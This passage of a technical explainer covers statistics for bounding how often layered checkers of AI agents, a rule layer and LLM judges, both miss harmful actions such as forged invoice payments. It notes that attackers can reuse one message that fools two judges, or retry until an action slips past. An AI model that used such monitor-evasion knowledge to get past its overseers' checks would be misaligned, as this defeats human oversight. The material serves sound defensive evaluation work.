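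U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

On Yang's first corpus, the rule layer and a judge had no joint misses in 129 harmful actions, so the limit is 2.3%. At that rate, a company whose agents propose 10 harmful actions a day could have 84 joint misses a year. With a limit of 0.1%, it could have about four.

The next table shows roughly how many harmful actions a test needs, depending on how many joint misses it finds.

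| Joint misses found | Actions needed for a limit of 1% | Actions needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

A pair that meets the target may still fail the test. If the true joint miss rate is 0.05%, half the target in the last column, a test of 3,000 actions will contain no joint misses only about 22% of the time. The evaluator should plan a larger test and fix its size in advance.

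The actions also have to differ from one another. Tunctürk and colleagues ran three models ten times on each of nine chemical substances. The upper end of their range for the majority vote's failure rate was 6% when they treated every run as a separate case, but 41% when they counted each substance once. Three thousand variations on a few forged invoices would have the same problem.

Counting joint misses directly is better than multiplying limits for each checker. The rule layer and one of the judges shared 7 misses in 560 actions, which gives an upper limit of 2.3% on their joint miss rate. Multiplying the limit on the judge's miss rate (13.4%) by the limit on the rule layer's miss rate among the judge's 59 misses (23%) gives 3.1%, which is higher because each limit has its own margin for error and the margins multiply too. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*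 (2026), which studies search systems made of several components, recommends the direct count for this reason. It adds that as the earlier components improve, they leave fewer misses on which to test the next one.

### Why a limit on phi is less useful

An evaluator can turn a limit on the joint miss rate into one on phi by rearranging the earlier formula:

phi = (P(both miss) − pq) ÷ √[p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)]

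For the rule layer and the judge, p is 13.4% and q is 10.5%, so a joint miss rate of 2.3% gives a phi of 0.09. But p and q are also estimates, and if they are lower, the same joint miss rate implies more dependence. To be 95% sure of all three figures at once, the evaluator must allow for a joint miss rate of 2.7%, with separate rates as low as 10.5% and 7.9%. This raises the limit on phi to just over 0.2, although the estimate from the data is −0.02.

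With fewer cases, phi is even less informative. Suppose two checkers each miss 8 of 129 harmful actions and never miss the same one. Even if we treat each checker's miss rate as exact, the 2.3% upper limit on the joint miss rate allows a phi of 0.33, as high as that of the least correlated pair of judges in Yang's study under strict scoring.

Phi also becomes unstable as checkers improve, because its denominator shrinks towards zero, and it is undefined if one checker never misses. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) therefore uses the probability that two components fail together, which remains defined and has an exact one-sided bound. This is also the probability the operator wants, and converting a bound on phi into a bound on it would require the separate miss rates.

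### Testing for independence

Yang found no significant correlation between the rule layer and any judge. This doesn't establish that they fail independently, because an ordinary significance test assumes independence and rejects it only when there is strong evidence against it. A small sample often can't provide that evidence, even when the checkers' failures are correlated.

An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator chooses how much dependence would be small enough to ignore, and the data must rule out anything larger. Yang registered such a test in advance, with odds ratios between 0.5 and 2 counting as close enough to independence. To pass, a pair's whole 90% confidence interval had to fall inside that range. No pair passed under primary scoring:

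| Rule layer paired with | 90% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.31 to 10.02 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.56 to 2.32 |
| Claude Opus | 0.37 to 1.79 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.36 to 1.35 |

The first three pairs had too little data to pass even if the measured odds ratio had been exactly 1. The fourth passed under strict scoring (p = 0.046), but not after correction for testing four pairs (p = 0.184).

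The intervals for Opus and Sonnet both end below 2. Those pairs failed the independence test at the lower end, because the data couldn't rule out misses that overlap much less than independent ones would. That is a good reason not to call their misses independent, but it isn't a problem for an operator, who only wants to know that the overlap isn't too large.

Yang had also registered a looser criterion, a phi between −0.30 and 0.30. The limit of 0.30 was the smallest correlation that Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues had found among layers of jailbreak defences. All four rule-layer pairs met the criterion. As a control, Yang also applied it to the six pairs of judges. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet met it despite an odds ratio of 8.5. The plan stated that a criterion such a pair could meet would not count as evidence of independence, so Yang discarded it.

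Yang registered the plan already knowing the rule layer's odds ratios from an older set of verdicts, and one of them, 2.19, lay outside the stricter range. But the plan's limits came from outside the study, and Yang kept them when they led to an unwelcome result.

### Limits when nobody has tested all the checkers together

Sometimes an operator has results for each checker, or for some pairs, but has never run the whole arrangement on one set of actions. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a way to bound the chance of joint failure from such partial data, without assuming anything about how failures are linked.

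With two checkers, every harmful action belongs to one of four groups: both miss it (a), only the first misses it (b), only the second misses it (c), or both catch it (d). The shares have to satisfy a few conditions:

- none of them is negative, and a + b + c + d = 1
- a + b lies within the confidence limits for the first checker's miss rate
- a + c lies within the confidence limits for the second checker's miss rate

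A *linear program*, which finds the largest or smallest value that such conditions allow, then gives the largest possible a. Suppose two judges each missed 59 of 560 actions, but reviewed separate sets. Each miss rate could be as high as 13.4%, so the largest possible a is also 13.4%, with b and c at zero. If the judges had reviewed the same 560 actions and shared 29 misses, counting those shared misses directly would lower the limit to 7.0%.

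For two checkers, the program therefore only confirms the simpler limits. It is more useful for three or more, because the answer is harder to see. In the earlier example, three judges each miss 10% of harmful actions, and each pair jointly misses 2%. The program would put the share that all three miss between 0 and 2%.

Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the method to four agents that ran on one model and each attempted the same 717 jobs. They looked for the lowest possible rate at which all four succeed. To limit how often all the corroborators in a set miss, one would instead look for the highest possible rate at which they all miss.

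| What they measured | Range if the measurements were exact | Certified minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Success of each agent and each pair (10 figures) | 50.8% to 55.7% | 24.55% |
| The same, plus each group of three (14 figures) | 52.7% to 53.4% | 41.16% |

All four agents succeeded on 53.3% of the jobs. Adding the groups of three raised the certified minimum by 16.6 percentage points without any new jobs. The minimum is still well below 53.3% because all the method's confidence limits must hold at once, which makes each one wide. Counting the jobs on which all four succeeded gives a lower limit of about 50%, so a direct count is better whenever someone has run the whole arrangement.

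Software can't tell from a table of results whether the checkers ran on the same cases, so Bhardwaj and colleagues have their program use the cautious method unless the user states that the cases were the same. If the user forgets to state this, the limit is weaker than necessary but still valid, but it may be false if the user states it wrongly.

The calculation doubles in size with each added component, so it is feasible for the small groups in these experiments but not for a pipeline of fifty stages.

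### Why more data can make a fitted model worse

Analysts can try to fill the gaps with a statistical model of how failures are linked. A common choice is the *Gaussian one-factor model*, in which a single hidden factor raises or lowers every component's chance of failing. The analyst fits the model to the measured rates for single components and pairs, then uses it to predict how often all the components succeed together.

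Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed a case where the Gaussian model can be wrong. Three components each succeed on 60% of jobs, and each pair succeeds together on 46.5%. The model predicts that all three succeed on 39.2%. But in another pattern with exactly the same rates for single components and pairs, all three succeed on only 33.0%, so no amount of data on single components and pairs can show which pattern is correct.

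The team simulated both situations and calculated a 95% lower limit from the fitted model each time. A sound limit should be at or below the true rate in about 95% of simulations.

| Number of jobs | Limit correct when the model is wrong | Limit correct when the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 36% | 95% |
| 500 | 7% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 94% |

With few jobs, the margin for error is wide enough that the limit sometimes falls below the true value by luck. As the data grow, the margin shrinks and the limit settles near 39.2%, which is too high. The linear program's limit was correct in all 1,600 simulations, but lower than necessary. The same caution applies to the curve Han fitted to chains of checkers.

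### The beta factor

Safety engineers have long needed to allow for shared failures in systems too reliable to test exhaustively. The *beta factor*, β, is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause which disables its backup as well. If two components each fail with probability p, and their remaining failures are independent, then

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

When β is 0, this is the product of the two failure rates, as it would be if the components failed independently. When β is 1, the second component adds nothing. Yang's two judges have miss rates of 10.5% and a joint miss rate of 5.2%, which gives a β of about 0.46.

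According to the formula, improving the judges helps little if β stays the same. If both judges missed only 1% of harmful actions, independence would predict a joint miss rate of 0.01%, but with a β of 0.46 the joint rate would be 0.46%.

The international safety standard IEC 61508 provides a checklist for estimating β. Engineers score a system's design and operation, then convert the total into a value for β. The scores are based on generic assumptions about industrial equipment, so they are a poor substitute for measuring β on a pair of language models.

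Tunctürk and colleagues used a version of the beta factor (β) for their three models. They had no measurement of it, so they tried values from 0 to 1, and the upper end of their range for the panel's failure rate rose only from 6.1% to 7.1%. Their β is a share of the strongest model's failures, and that model hardly ever failed. They suggest estimating β from how often the models disagree on new cases.

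### Multiplying by the chance that a checker is flawed

Multiplication is justified in one situation. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) developed the argument from the problem of assessing the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The station has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of software, too much for anyone to plausibly claim it had no faults. It was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so its designers might reasonably claim that it has no design faults.

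Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby call B *perfect* if it would never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it ran. The argument then takes three steps:

1. If B is perfect, the two systems never fail together.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A does.
3. Whether B has a flaw is a fixed fact about B. It doesn't change from one demand to the next, so A's failure on a particular demand reveals nothing about it, provided that both probabilities are known.

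It follows that

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

The third step doesn't work with two ordinary checkers, because both tend to fail on hard cases. A perfect checker avoids this problem because it handles hard cases as well as easy ones.

In practice, nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, and the assessors' doubts about them may be linked. If A fails in testing, for example, they may start to wonder whether the designers of both systems misunderstood the requirements. Littlewood and Rushby add a term, C, for the probability of a problem common to both:

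P(both fail) ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a plausible and cautious value of C for a system such as a reactor's. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) extends the analysis of such uncertain beliefs. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) relaxes the requirement to "quasi-perfection", a failure rate too low to matter in practice.

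Suppose the invoice company's judge misses 10% of harmful payments, and a program compares each account number with the supplier record. The company estimates a 2% chance that the program has a flaw and a 1% chance of a problem that defeats both checks. The chance that both checks fail is then at most 1% + (10% × 2%) = 1.2%. Most of that comes from the shared problem, such as an altered supplier record, so the company would gain more by protecting the record than by improving the judge.

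The 2% expresses how confident the assessors are in one program, not a share of payments. If the program has a flaw, the flaw will be there every day until someone fixes it. In the worst case, it would let through every harmful payment that the judge approves.

### Which rules could qualify

Yang's rule layer couldn't qualify as perfect, because it missed harmful actions in testing. According to Littlewood and Rushby, a single failure disproves the claim of perfection, and the engineers then have to replace the whole channel. A list of known bad commands will always have this problem, because someone can write a bad command that isn't on it.

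A rule that blocks everything except a short list of permitted actions is a better candidate. The company could state its rule in one sentence: payments may go only to accounts in the supplier record. A programmer could write the check in a few lines, test it thoroughly and perhaps prove mathematically that it enforces the rule.

But the proof would cover only the code. The claim would also fail if the program compared a different account number from the one the bank receives, or if the agent had another way to reach the bank. Jing's early approval system had a similar flaw, because it checked an action's description but not the file to be run.

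The rule also addresses only payments to the wrong account. It doesn't stop the agent from paying the same invoice twice, or from paying an inflated one to a genuine supplier. The company still relies on the judge alone for those payments, so the 1.2% limit doesn't cover them. And the rule blocks payments to every supplier that really has changed banks until someone updates the record.

A rule of this kind still limits the chance that both fail, even if an attacker can always fool the judge. P(A fails) is then 1, and the limit becomes C + P(B is imperfect), or 3% in the example. A pair of judges has no comparable protection, because an attacker who finds one message that fools both can reuse it.

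### What invalidates a limit

A bound measured on a benchmark applies only under the conditions of the test. Bhardwaj and colleagues say a certificate should specify the mix of tasks, the model versions and how the components are connected. If any of these changes, the certificate no longer applies.

Kinds of action that a benchmark didn't test can add more to the limit than all the kinds it did. Suppose a benchmark supports a limit of 0.1% on the chance that both checkers miss a harmful action, but 5% of the harmful actions in use are of a kind it didn't contain. Both checkers might miss all of those, so the overall limit rises to 5.1%. An operator can avoid this by not letting the agent take high-risk actions of an untested kind, or by sending them to a person.

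Each new model version needs a new test, even if the vendor describes it as an improvement, because miss rates can differ as widely as they did between the Claude Sonnet versions in Yang's study. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against tools that silently carry a certificate over to an upgraded model, and they have no estimate of how fast a certificate loses its value as conditions drift. A vendor may change the version without notice, so the harness should suspend the limit when its log shows that a different model is answering.

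A joint miss rate of 0.1% means that one in 1,000 harmful actions gets past both checkers when the actions resemble those in the test. Attackers also invalidate a limit on this rate, because they don't choose actions at random and can keep trying until one works.

### Measuring again after deployment

Tunctürk and colleagues suggest repeating the assessment whenever the model, the prompt or the mix of uses changes, and releasing the new version only if it passes. But each 95% limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so repeating the assessment many times will probably produce at least one wrong limit.

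*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) measured this effect in simulations of a document-search system that its operators recertify up to 100 times. When every certificate used the full 5% allowance, at least one was wrong in 99% of the simulations. When the certificates shared a single allowance, the rate of wrong certificates and false alarms together stayed below 6%. Sharing requires more data: to support a monthly limit of 0.1%, a company needs 3,000 harmful actions a month with no joint misses to be 95% sure of each limit separately, but about 5,500 to be 95% sure of all twelve limits in a year.

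Another option is a method that stays valid however often someone looks at the results. Bhardwaj and colleagues keep a running score that starts at 1. To certify that the checkers together catch more than 99.9% of harmful actions, the evaluator would multiply the score after each action by

1 + λ × (y − 0.999)

Here y is 1 if at least one checker caught the action and 0 if both missed it, and λ is a number the evaluator chooses beforehand. If the true catch rate is 99.9% or less, the score tends not to grow, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore check the score daily and issue the certificate as soon as it reaches 20. In 8,000 simulated runs for each of six values of λ, the rate of false certificates never exceeded 4.7%.

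With λ at 0.5, the score reaches 20 after about 6,000 actions without a joint miss. Each joint miss roughly halves the score, which adds about 1,400 actions to the total needed. A λ close to 1 lowers that total towards 3,000, but a single joint miss then erases almost all of the accumulated score.

Such a certificate describes the past and never lapses. To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues fed a certified process 340 failures in a row, and the certificate remained in force, as the theory predicts. An operator needs a separate alarm to detect whether the checkers have got worse.

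All these methods need harmful actions with known outcomes, which are rare in real use. Suppose again that a company's agents propose 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. An auditor examines 3,000 randomly chosen actions that the checkers approved and finds nothing wrong. The auditor can conclude that at most 0.1% of approved actions are harmful, but that is about 10 a day, as many as the agents propose. The result is therefore consistent with checkers that miss every harmful action. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* shows formally that an audit that finds no relevant cases cannot bound the miss rate below 100%.

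The company would do better to sample from its riskiest proposals. The sample should include those the checkers blocked, because the joint miss rate is a share of all harmful proposals. If all 10 harmful actions each day are among the 200 riskiest, an auditor who examines 20 of those at random will find about one a day. If the auditor finds no joint misses, the results support an upper limit on the joint miss rate of 1% after 10 months and 0.1% after about eight years. Examining all 200 each day would reach the same limits in a tenth of the time. The auditor also has to judge each action from evidence the checkers didn't use, for example by phoning the supplier, or the audit will miss what they missed.
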